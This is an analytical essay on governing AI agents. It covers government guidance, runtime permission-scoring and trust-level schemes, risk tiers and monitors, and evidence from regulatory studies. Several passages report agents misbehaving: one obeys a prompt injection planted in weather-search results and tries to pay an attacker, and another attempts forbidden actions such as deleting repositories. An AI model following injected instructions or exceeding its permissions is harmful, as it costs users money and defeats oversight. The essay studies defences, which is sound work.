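Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (October 2025) is an optional guide for New South Wales government agencies, and most of it is procedure. Each agent gets a named owner, and the agency works through 17 checks before a pilot and 13 more before full use, including approval by a senior official. The guide also tells owners to limit the agent's authority by deciding what it may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what only people may do, and to prevent the agent from changing these limits. It suggests a quota of three to five agents per owner as well. The quota restricts the organisation rather than each agent's powers, but an owner could hardly supervise forty agents.

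Australia's federal government followed in June 2026, when its Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) extended its technical standard for AI to cover agents. The *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* is best-practice guidance that the DTA expects government agencies to apply, and it separates what they "must" do from what they "should" do. Agencies must make a person accountable for each agent's decisions, monitor agents continuously, restrict each agent to the information and tools it needs, and plan for kill switches. They must also assess their data as fit for the agent's level of autonomy before going beyond early experiments.

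Under the DTA's addendum, agencies must provide ways for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions, but only "should" require approval for high-impact tools. An approval requirement makes an agent wait before deleting records, for example, while someone who can only intervene may not notice until the records are gone.

Singapore puts more weight on limits. Its framework for agents dates from January 2026. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The current version, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, recommends limiting an agent's tools, its freedom to plan its own steps and the damage it can do if it malfunctions. IMDA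 prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. A model may disregard an instruction not to use a tool, so withholding access to the tool is more reliable.

| Guidance | Status | Main procedures | Main limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, October 2025 | Optional | A named owner, checklists, senior approval before full use | Whatever limits the owner sets and locks |
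| Australian government, June 2026 | The DTA expects agencies to apply it | An accountable person, human oversight, continuous monitoring | Access only to the tools and information the agent needs |
| Singapore, May 2026 version | Voluntary | Risk assessment, testing, audits of human approvals | Limits on tools, autonomy and impact; a person's approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions |

All three therefore prescribe both procedures and limits, but they leave each organisation to write the limits. In one of IMDA's case studies, a business software company called Dayos deployed an agent on its IT help desk. The company first scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, fell in the lowest tier, where the agent acts without an engineer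 and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30 percent, such as diagnosing a failed connection between two systems, the agent may propose a fix but an engineer must approve it. The agent may not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

Dayos's tiers restrict the agent itself, unlike most of those in New South Wales. But they rate each type of request in advance, so a password reset gets the same treatment during a cyberattack as at any other time. IMDA notes that authorisation systems typically use permissions fixed in advance, while agents in complex settings need permissions that may change with context and risk. Tencent's programming agent, another of IMDA's cases, already adjusts permissions in a limited way. If a user has approved a command for routine use and a later version of it looks suspicious, the agent may have to ask again.

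### Permission by score

Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, proposes software that sits between an agent and its tools and scores every action before it happens:

score = min(100, action + resource + context + history + anomaly)

- The action itself counts for 0 points if the agent only reads something and 35 if it makes a payment.
- The resource adds 0 points if it is public, 15 if it is sensitive and 45 if it is restricted.
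- The context adds 15 points outside working hours and 20 if the request comes from outside the organisation's network.
- The agent's history over the past 24 hours adds 20 points for a recent refusal and 15 for an unusual number of requests.
- Repeated patterns add up to 30 points as an anomaly.

At the standard setting, the software approves an action that scores 0 to 39, sends one that scores 40 to 69 to a person and refuses anything from 70 up. The same action can therefore get three different answers:

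| Action | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A payment with nothing else against it | 35 | Approved |
| The same payment after a recent refusal | 35 + 20 = 55 | A person decides |
| The same payment after a recent refusal and outside working hours | 35 + 20 + 15 = 70 | Refused |
| Reading a restricted record | 0 + 45 = 45 | A person decides |
| A payment from a restricted account | 35 + 45 = 80 | Refused |

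The first two parts of the score are ratings made in advance, much like the tiers at Dayos. The other three follow current risk, so the agent's permissions can change within seconds without anyone reclassifying it. If an agent receives three refusals in ten minutes, the software blocks it completely for a while. This block is the fallback state.

The software keeps a history because individually acceptable actions can add up to harm. Fernandez tested this with 500 requests to transfer money, each scoring 35 on its own. A scoring system with no memory approved all 500. The protocol approved only two without involving a person. It began to involve a person after three requests and began to refuse after eleven. The test shows that the counting works, but not that the protocol can distinguish fraud from payroll. A company with 500 employees makes 500 similar payments at the end of every month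 and would need different settings for them to be approved.

Coarse categories can also block legitimate actions. In a small test with a real language model, Fernandez planted instructions telling the agent to send money to an attacker in the results of a weather search. The agent tried twice, and the protocol refused both times because any transfer from a restricted account scores at least 80. It then refused a legitimate $50 transfer to a savings account, because the score doesn't depend on the amount or the recipient. That was the third refusal, so the agent also lost all its permissions for five minutes. Fernandez points out that a real deployment would class a savings account as sensitive rather than restricted, which would lower the score to 50 and refer the transfer to a person. The quality of the live score therefore depends on how carefully somebody labelled the accounts beforehand.

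### Losing authority at once and regaining it slowly

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, score the agent's general condition instead of each action. Their Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy gives an agent one of six levels of authority, from 0 to 5, according to a readiness score:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

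Trust, stability and risk each run from 0 to 1, and the levels change at readiness scores of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. At every new reading the policy applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last reading, the agent drops at once to the level that matches its new score, unless it is already lower.
2. If readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current band for three readings in a row, the agent rises by one level.
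3. Otherwise it stays where it is.

Suppose an agent has a trust score of 0.70, stability of 0.80 and risk of 0.20. Its readiness is 0.55, which puts it at level 3. After a serious error, trust falls to 0.40 and stability to 0.60, while risk rises to 0.70. Readiness is now 0.24, and the agent drops to level 1 in a single reading. To reach level 2, it needs readiness of at least 0.40 for three readings. To return to level 3, it then needs at least 0.55 for three more, so the full recovery takes at least six readings.

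If its readiness recovers only to 0.54, the agent stays at level 2, although an agent with the same score and no previous error could be at level 3. This difference is part of the policy's purpose, though it may seem unfair to the agent's users. A failing agent with too much authority can do lasting damage, while an unnecessary approval request takes a person a few minutes.

Shihab and colleagues simulated 100 sequences of 100 readings each. In every sequence, the agent's condition suddenly worsened at reading 40 and began to recover at reading 60. They compared their policy with a symmetric one, which needs three readings in a row to lower an agent's level as well as to raise it. In another experiment, they spread the same decline over several readings. "Excess authority" in the table means a level higher than the readiness score supports.

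| Average result | Trust-Responsive policy | Symmetric policy |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before authority first falls | 0 readings | 2 readings |
| Delay before it first rises again | 10.72 readings | 17.14 readings |
| Excess authority after a sudden decline | 0.8 of 20 readings | 9.8 of 20 |
| Excess authority, decline spread over 5 readings | 18.9 of 20 | 10.1 of 20 |
| Excess authority, decline spread over 10 readings | 18.2 of 20 | 10.3 of 20 |
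| Excess authority, decline spread over 20 readings | 15.9 of 20 | 9.9 of 20 |

Although the policy was designed to restore authority slowly, it took the first step up sooner than the other policy, probably because it had cut authority more deeply. A deeper cut leaves the agent at a lower level, from which the first step requires less readiness. The delay in the table covers only this first step, and in about two-thirds of the sequences that delay was the same under both policies.

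More importantly, the policy fails when the decline is gradual. The agent's readiness fell by about 0.31 in total. Spread over ten readings, that is roughly 0.03 each time, which is too little to trigger the first rule, so the agent keeps its authority however low its score falls. The symmetric policy does react, though late, because it compares the score itself with the edge of the band. The distance rule for factory robots avoids this fault in the same way, by responding to how near a person is. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger for low readiness, but they haven't tested one.

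The simulation tested the rule without real agents, so it does not yet show how agents would behave under it. The six levels carried no actual permissions, and nobody had calibrated the weights or the bands against real failures. The simulation also used preset trust scores, while an organisation would have to estimate them.

### How many clean trials a promotion needs

Some schemes give an agent more freedom after a fixed number of successes, such as ten actions in a row that a person approved. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, who built a gate for the commands that agents run on a computer, calculate how little ten successes prove. If an agent fails at a rate ε and its trials are independent, the probability of N clean trials in a row is (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>. At 95 percent confidence, N clean trials rule out a failure rate once that probability is no more than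 5 percent, so the number needed is:

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε), rounded up

An agent that failed 25.9 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of getting through ten trials without a mistake. Ten clean trials therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 26 percent. Stricter standards need far more evidence:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed in a row | Average number of reviews to get there |
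|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

The last column is much higher because Taneja and Weber's gate resets the count to zero whenever a person rejects an action. The column also assumes that the agent fails exactly as often as the first column states. An agent that failed less often would need fewer reviews. For example, one that failed once in 1,000 actions would need about 820 reviews, on average, to reach 598 clean ones in a row.

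The 26 percent figure is an upper limit, not a forecast. Taneja and Weber note that if every failure rate were equally likely beforehand, the chance of a failure on the eleventh action would be about 8 percent. Passing the stricter test doesn't make an agent safe to leave unattended for many actions. At a failure rate of 0.5 percent, it would fail about five times in 1,000 actions.

The weakest part of the argument is that a person judged every trial, and more trials cannot fix this. A trial counts as clean when the reviewer approves it, so an overworked reviewer who approves everything will give any agent a perfect record. Once promoted, the agent works without that reviewer. The trials also tend to resemble one another, and 598 small edits to the same document are weak evidence of how the agent will handle a different kind of task. Taneja and Weber concede both points and treat their numbers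 as a minimum.

The reviews also burden the people who do them. Taneja and Weber ran a live agent through 53 "skills", or packaged instructions for particular jobs. Their gate stopped it 170 times, about three times per skill, and 145 of those stops were for ordinary commands. At the rate for ordinary commands, an agent that needed 392 reviews to meet the 5 percent standard would have to work through more than 140 skills first. IMDA warns that people asked to approve too much stop paying attention, and suggests watching for reviewers who answer very quickly or rarely refuse.

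The scheme never grants autonomy for 13 of its 33 classes of action, however clean the record. These include deleting a code repository, changing access rights and reading stored passwords. If a command falls into several classes, the most severe one applies. The agent attempted an action from the forbidden classes in 23 of the 53 skills, and the gate stopped it each time. Like the EU's ban on inferring workers' emotions, these limits stay fixed whatever the evidence about past performance. This is sound for irreversible actions, because a good record makes a disaster less likely, but the damage would still be permanent.

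### AgentRunner: fitting the review to the task

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, leave the agent's limits alone and vary how much review its work gets. Their system, AgentRunner, carries out office tasks on a commercial platform for companies that manage chains of stores. It scores each task as follows:

risk = 0.35 × severity of the operation + 0.25 × number of items affected + 0.25 × crossing a boundary between brands or locations + 0.15 × recent failure rate

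Each part runs from 0 to 1. Together with a few fixed rules, the score assigns the task to one of three tiers:

| Tier | Share of tasks | Review | Success | Risky operations that went ahead unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 54.7% | Automatic checks only | 92.1% | 1.2% |
| Standard | 30.4% | A second AI model reviews the plan | 86.5% | 0.3% |
| Full | 14.9% | Further models also check the result and try to repair failures | 83.8% | 0.0% |

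Pan and Hou tested AgentRunner on 537 real tasks collected over four weeks, and compared it with a version that gave every task the full review. AgentRunner completed 88.9 percent of the tasks, against 85.2 percent with full review. The share of risky operations that went ahead unreviewed was similar, at 0.5 percent against 0.6 percent. The average task cost 4.1 cents instead of 9.8 and took 22 seconds instead of 42. A single agent with no review completed 62.4 percent of the tasks, and 12.8 percent of its risky operations went ahead unreviewed.

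The cost saving is the best supported of these results. Pan and Hou attribute the higher success rate to avoiding the time-outs and needless interruptions that full review caused in simple tasks. That is plausible, but a gap of 3.7 points on 537 tasks could be chance, and they report a significance test only for the cost. The safety result is weaker still, because the uncertainty around the unreviewed share of 0.5 percent runs from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. That share also measures missing reviews rather than harm, so it would not include a bad action that the reviewing model approved. The review does seem to matter, since the unreviewed share rose to 6.3 percent when Pan and Hou removed the model that checks plans.

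The differences between these tiers are procedural, even though the system applies the procedures while it runs and other AI models carry out most of them. The behavioural limits are the same in every tier. Each action has to pass through a gateway that checks the user's permissions and holds riskier actions until a person confirms them. A task can move to a higher tier partway through, for instance if the agent turns out to need to change data, but the agent can't move it back down. This rule matters because about 3.4 percent of tasks start in the wrong tier.

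### What a combined score can miss

AgentRunner's formula uses a weighted sum, so low scores on some factors can mask a grave risk. An operation of the highest severity scores just over 0.35 if it affects a single item, stays within one brand and belongs to a type of task that has never failed. That is well below the 0.60 at which full review begins, although the severity alone should have been enough to require it. Canada's impact questionnaire has a similar weakness.

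In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) use what they call a critical dimension to keep a low average score from hiding a serious risk. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how reversible its actions are and how sensitive its data are. Any single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, which brings controls such as third-party validation. An agent that scores 3 on reversibility and 1 on the other eleven dimensions therefore goes into the top tier, even though its average is only 1.17.

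This rule, by contrast, puts too many agents in the highest tier. Long-term memory also scores 3, so an assistant that remembers which restaurants its user likes would be in the same tier as one that can empty a bank account. If each dimension had an independent 10 percent chance of a top score, 72 percent of all agents would be in the highest tier, and an organisation could no longer use the tiers to decide where to focus its effort. Letting fewer dimensions trigger the top tier on their own would probably work better.

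Adding up points can also exaggerate risk. If every read-only tool adds 1 point and a tool that moves money adds 10, an agent with twelve read-only tools scores higher than an agent whose only tool moves money. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for banks, caps the total points for tools so that a long list of them can never lift an agent into a higher tier by itself.

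Some risks are not visible in any single action. Fernandez's history catches repetition, such as the 500 transfers, but harm can also come from a combination of actions that are each unremarkable. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that their gate would miss an agent with far more access to private data than its job requires, since each use of the data might look reasonable. IMDA describes errors that spread from step to step. For example, if an agent invents a figure for warehouse stock, later orders based on that figure may look normal but be far too large. An assessment before launch has an advantage with such risks because the assessor can look at the whole design and ask why the agent needs the data.

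The thresholds rest on little evidence. A score of 70 in Fernandez's protocol is a total of points that somebody chose, not a 70 percent probability. Pan and Hou set their weights and cut-offs from 120 tasks that experts had labelled, and apply them unchanged to every customer. Taneja and Weber's tolerable failure rates are their own proposal.

A badly set threshold can make a monitor useless. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated a monitor that compares an agent's recorded reasoning with approved examples and flags the agent when they diverge. With a common method of setting the threshold, it flagged about 90 percent of the highest-tier agents that were working normally. A method that matched how the monitor takes its samples removed these false alarms. An organisation could test a permission threshold by comparing the outcomes of actions that scored just below it and just above it. If the threshold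 is 40, and people approve nearly every action that scores between 40 and 45 with no harm following, the threshold is too low. This test requires records of outcomes, which a new system doesn't have.

### Why a high tier should not mean quarantine

Narayanan and Nagaraj explain why a bank should not add an agent's fixed risk rating to a live estimate of its condition and shut down any agent whose total is too high. If the bank quarantined agents at 80 points, a trading agent with an inherent risk of 85 could never run, even if it passed every test. An email summariser with an inherent risk of 20 could fail a test, collect 50 penalty points and keep running.

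The framework therefore uses the two ratings for different purposes. The tier reflects the harm an agent could do, its autonomy and its tools, and determines how much testing it needs. An agent in the highest tier must pass tests with hostile inputs and supply at least 500 samples of its reasoning before it may leave development, while one in the lowest tier needs only a check of its outputs. Quarantine removes an agent's permission to run if it, or another agent whose work it relies on, fails validation. In the terms used for other schemes, inherent risk sets the procedural requirements and current risk triggers the behavioural limit.

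Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated a bank with 17 agents, some of which used the output of others. When one high-tier agent failed, the framework blocked the six agents that depended on it, directly or through another agent. The other ten kept working, including three in the highest tier. This result follows from how they define the rule, so it confirms that the software works as intended, but not whether six was the right number to block. Some of the six may hardly have used the faulty output.

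Quarantine also needs a fallback. Narayanan and Nagaraj let an agent's status change automatically when the company behind its underlying model releases a new version, because the earlier tests may no longer apply. If a bank built all 17 agents on the same model, one update could take them all out of service at once, much as a power cut stopped Waymo's cars across San Francisco. The bank would then need enough staff who still know how to do the work.

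## Whether procedures and limits reduce harm: the evidence

Procedures and limits served different purposes in the simulated bank, but a regulator can't learn from a simulation which of them prevents more harm. Better evidence comes from rules that have been in force. Much of that evidence predates AI, and most studies of AI rules measure whether organisations complied rather than whether anyone was better off.

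### The argument for making firms manage their own risks

Coglianese and Crum argue that fixed limits suit AI badly. A regulator can write one rule for a class of products if the products are similar, stay similar and cause harm in ways people understand. But AI systems differ in purpose, design and training data, and they change quickly. The developer also knows far more about its own system than any official does.

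A fixed rule can therefore fail to prevent the harm it was written to prevent. If a regulator banned developers from using race as a variable, a model could still learn to discriminate from postcodes that correlate with race. The ban could even make discrimination worse by stopping developers from checking for it. In another of their examples, a model that reads chest X-rays might classify scans by the timestamp in the corner instead of the patient's lungs. No official would think to write a rule against that, but a company that had to compare its model's reasoning with a radiologist's might find it.

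Coglianese and Crum call fixed limits "guardrails" and propose "leashes" instead. Under this approach, the law would require each firm to describe its system's purpose, identify how the system could fail, test and monitor it, and correct problems, with outside audits. They apply this to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night.

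The leash metaphor makes the proposal look a little better than it is. A leash stops the dog whether or not its owner has a plan, so it is a behavioural limit, whereas management-based regulation requires the owner to have a plan for holding the dog.

A firm can follow every required procedure and still run a harmful system. Suppose the vendor of a CV-screening tool writes a risk plan, tests for bias, trains its staff and passes an audit of its paperwork. If the tool still rejects older applicants unfairly, these steps have not helped them, even though the vendor has met its procedural duties. Coglianese and Crum accept that firms may "go through the motions" unless somebody audits them. But Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, points out that an assessment relies on expertise and information that only the system's creators have, so the firm keeps some discretion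 however the law is worded. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) warns that procedures meant to protect marginalised groups from government AI may be "performative and ineffective".

Audits also need skilled auditors. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* compares regulators of pipelines and offshore oil. The US offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and they completed over 20,000 inspections a year because they used checklists. Judging whether a company manages its risks well takes much longer. Canada's energy regulator could need nearly a year to audit one operator's management systems, and the US pipeline regulator struggled to hire and keep people who could do such work. An AI regulator would compete for staff with some of the best-paying companies in the world.

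The argument from variety is strongest for general-purpose models. Coglianese and Crum themselves say that an AI-assisted brake could reasonably have to pass the same performance test as any other brake. The distance rule for robots and the following distances for lane-keeping cars are performance limits of this kind.

### Pollution plans in 14 American states

The best test of management-based regulation comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 US states required factories to study their production processes and write plans for reducing pollution, but did not set the size of the reductions or the methods. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) tested whether releases fell further where these laws applied, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants.

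The comparison between states matters because pollution was changing everywhere. Suppose releases from a typical plant fell from 100,000 to 60,000 pounds in the states with planning laws, and from 100,000 to 80,000 elsewhere. The planning laws could then account for at most 20,000 pounds of the fall, not 40,000. Even this estimate is reliable only if releases from both groups of plants would have fallen equally without the laws. It could be misleading if, say, the states that passed the laws were also inspecting factories more often.

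Bennear found that plants under the planning laws cut their releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. She also examined whether plants had simply reported fewer chemicals, which could make releases appear to fall. Coglianese and Nash, citing her companion study, report that the plants cut releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. The benefit appears to have worn off about six years after a state adopted its law, which may be because the first plan finds the cheap reductions and later plans mostly repeat it.

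Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, studied a broader set of state programmes, which offered technical advice, training, grants and awards, and in some states charged fees or penalised plants that failed to report. They followed 6,486 plants from 1988 to 2003. The programmes did not require anyone to pollute less, and they were not the same as Bennear's planning laws, so the estimates below measure different policies:

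| | Bennear | Bui and Kapon |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Compulsory planning in 14 states | State pollution-prevention programmes, mostly advice and incentives |
| Plants | Just over 31,000 | 6,486 that reported every year |
| Extra fall in releases | Nearly 60,000 pounds | 11.0%, or 17.7% without chemicals covered by the Clean Air Act |

The average plant in Bui and Kapon's sample released about 197,000 pounds a year. Eleven percent of that is roughly 22,000 pounds, and 60,000 pounds is about 30 percent. Compulsory planning may have worked better than advice, but the samples differ too much to be sure. Bui and Kapon kept only plants that reported in all 16 years, which excludes those that opened, closed or dropped below the reporting threshold.

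Bui and Kapon found that releases fell by 28.0 percent in states that adopted a programme before 1990, but found no statistically significant effect in states that adopted one later. They think factories in the later states had already learned from others in their industry. If so, comparing states underestimates the programmes' effect, because some of the benefit reached factories in other states.

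The same study shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can overstate a programme's effect. Average releases were more than 31 percent lower after states adopted their programmes, but Bui and Kapon attribute only 11 percentage points of that drop to the programmes. Bennear and Coglianese (2004), in *Evaluating Environmental Policies*, give a similar warning about a conventional rule. Sulphur dioxide fell faster in US counties that faced stricter air-pollution rules, but after allowing for other causes, the economist Michael Greenstone found that the rules explained only a small and generally insignificant part of the fall.

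### What the pollution studies can support

Planning requirements can reduce harm even when the law sets no limit, which supports Coglianese and Crum's case. They cite a decline in food-borne illness after US regulators required juice producers to plan for hazards. But three other studies that Coglianese and Nash describe are less encouraging. Suppliers whose customers made them adopt environmental management systems reported better energy use and recycling and fewer spills, but no difference on other measures. In a voluntary programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements had happened before the programme began. On Boston's Charles River, inspections and enforcement accounted for much of the improvement.

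In that earlier article, Coglianese and Nash concluded that management-based strategies were unlikely to bring benefits large or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection. Bennear and Coglianese, in *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, similarly call the gains from flexible rules "marginal and at times only potential". Coglianese's later enthusiasm for using the management-based approach in AI therefore rests more on the difficulty of writing fixed rules than on evidence that the approach has greatly reduced harm.

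Factories could also measure their harm more easily than most AI developers can. Their chemical releases were counted in pounds and appeared in a public database, whereas nobody publishes the number of people a hiring tool wrongly rejects. Factories also saved money by wasting less solvent, but an employer that rejects a good applicant may never find out, and most of the harm falls on the applicant. Bui and Kapon found that filing fees and penalties for non-reporting changed releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor, which suggests that similar measures may work less well for harms that are hard to see.

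Fixed limits can do much better when the hazard is well understood. Gray and Shadbegian studied about 150 pulp and paper mills under a 1998 US rule that aimed to cut toxic releases. Chloroform fell by almost exactly the 99 percent the regulator had predicted, but other toxic air pollutants fell by less than predicted, and not always significantly. The 99 percent can't be fairly compared with Bennear's figure, because it concerns one chemical in one industry, while hers covers thousands of different factories. It still suggests that a regulator who can identify and measure the harm should set a limit rather than only require a plan.

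Regulators often combine the two. According to the National Academies, US pipeline operators must use a standard electrical method to protect steel pipes from external corrosion, because it works almost everywhere. They must also write their own plans to stop people digging into the pipe, because that risk depends on whether the pipe runs under a farm or a suburb. Small gas companies complained that such plans were impractical with so few engineers, and preferred to be told what to do.

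### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful test because it requires an audit of the system's results, not just of the firm's paperwork. Since July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

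The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. Federal guidelines on hiring have long treated anything below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum, so it imposes a procedural requirement without a behavioural limit. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

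Few employers seem to have published an audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audits (fewer than one for every twenty employers) and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law. Some used no such tool. Others could decide that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. An employer could also have paid for an audit, disliked the result and stopped using the tool, in which case the law would have worked without leaving evidence that an outsider could find. Wright and colleagues call the outcome "null compliance" because an outsider can't distinguish an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law.

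The New York State Comptroller's auditors had better access but reached a similar conclusion in their audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters went to the wrong place.

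A complaint-based system was always likely to fail here, because applicants see only the rejection, and non-compliant employers omit the notice that would tell them software was used.

Both studies measure whether employers followed the procedure, not whether the audits made hiring fairer. Testing that would require comparing selection rates before and after an audit, and with those of employers that did no audit. The evidence counts against the law as the city enforced it, but it doesn't show that bias audits are useless when employers carry them out.

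### High-impact AI in US agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, has a stronger sanction than New York's law. Federal agencies must stop using any "high-impact" AI system that does not comply with the memorandum's minimum practices. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the practices, which include testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

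This turns a procedural failure into a limit on the system. An agency that hasn't assessed its fraud-detection software has to switch the software off, even if it works perfectly, because the rule depends on paperwork rather than current risk. A fully documented system with a rising error rate would stay on unless the agency's own monitoring led it to act.

The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. This exception is reasonable in principle, because switching off software that spots failing aircraft parts over one late form could do more harm than leaving it on. But the official who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants to keep the system. The memorandum therefore requires agencies to report waivers to the budget office and publish summaries.

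Waivers and shutdowns are easy to count, but the counts don't show whether the deadline protected anybody. An agency that switched off ten systems might have discovered that all ten were dangerous, or it might have lacked the staff to write ten assessments. One that switched off none might have excellent systems, or might have labelled them as something other than high-impact. To tell whether the deadline helped, a researcher would need to know what the systems were doing wrong beforehand and what replaced them. A shutdown made things worse if the replacement was a slower office with a higher error rate.

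### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Many procedures, including Canada's requirement that a human make the final decision, depend on a person checking the output. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* observes that rules tend to address whether a person can technically intervene, but not whether that person is in a position to examine the case properly.

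Experiments on automation bias, or overtrust in computers, give reason to worry. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Dratsch and colleagues, who ran the experiment and published it in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, reported how often the radiologists chose the right category:

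| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. If the benefits assistant recommended 200 wrongful refusals a year and caseworkers corrected them at the same rates, very experienced staff would let about 109 through and inexperienced staff about 160.

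The experiment studied radiologists reading scans, so its numbers are only an illustration for caseworkers reading files. It was also a test with no patients depending on the answers, and people might take more care when the consequences are real. On the other hand, the experimenters planted many errors, while a good system makes few, and it is hard to stay alert for a mistake that appears once a month.

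The reviewer may also lack the time to act. Coglianese and Crum report that in the Arizona crash, the car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but could not classify her. The person employed to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone. In other cases the reviewer lacks authority. EDPS notes that people may be afraid to overrule a system in case it turns out to have been right.

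Human review may still work, but the EDPS concludes that adding a person is not enough. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* sets out what else organisations can do. They can cap each reviewer's workload, have two people check high-stakes decisions independently, and give staff the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. They can also plant errors and record how many the reviewers find.

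Planted errors would make a vague duty of oversight measurable. If a caseworker caught 24 of 30 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 80 percent, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from about 61 to 92 percent. An agency could then base a limit on the result, such as barring the assistant from recommending refusals in any office whose reviewers caught fewer than, say, 70 percent. The checklist also warns organisations against using software that reviewers must correct often to prevent harm.

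### Stock-market circuit breakers

Limits that depend on current conditions have been used for much longer in finance than in AI. Market-wide circuit breakers halt trading when a share index falls by a set percentage during the day. US exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987 to give traders time to find information and arrange funding instead of selling in a panic. In the terms used for AI systems, the fall in the index is the measure of current risk, the set percentage is the threshold, and the halt is the fallback state.

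China's stock market circuit breaker took effect at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, moved by 5 percent, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7 percent, it stopped for the rest of the day.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 January | On the first trading day under the rule, the index falls 5 percent soon after 1 p.m. Trading resumes after 15 minutes, and within minutes the fall reaches 7 percent and the market closes. |
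| 7 January | The index falls 5 percent in the first quarter of an hour. When trading resumes, it takes about two minutes to reach 7 percent, and the market closes before 10 a.m. |
| 8 January | The securities regulator, which announced its decision the night before, suspends the rule. |

The regulator said the rule had a "magnet effect". As the index nears the threshold, people who might have waited sell at once, because they fear being unable to sell when trading stops. Their selling pushes the index down to the threshold, so the rule helps cause the fall it was meant to contain.

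The timing on 7 January fits this explanation. After the first halt, investors knew that another fall of 2 percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. But prices could also have fallen that week because manufacturing data were weak, the currency was losing value, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. The index rose by about 2 percent on the day the rule was suspended, then fell much further during January without any circuit breaker. The episode is good evidence that the rule failed to calm the market, but weaker evidence that it caused the falls.

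The magnet effect is difficult to test because an index usually gets close to the threshold only when it is already falling fast, so researchers have to determine whether prices move faster near the threshold than they otherwise would have. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market in which investors disagree about the future and some have borrowed to invest. In the model, a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold and the market more likely to reach it. This shows that the effect can arise among rational traders, but does not establish that it is large in practice.

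Results from real markets conflict. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, used frequent price data from Taiwan, which limits how far each share's price can move in a day. They found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this for the lower limit. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the magnet effect of price limits*, found no such effect in Spain, where reaching the limit triggers a short auction instead of leaving traders stuck in their positions for the day. Both studies examined limits on single shares, so they are an imperfect guide to halts of a whole market.

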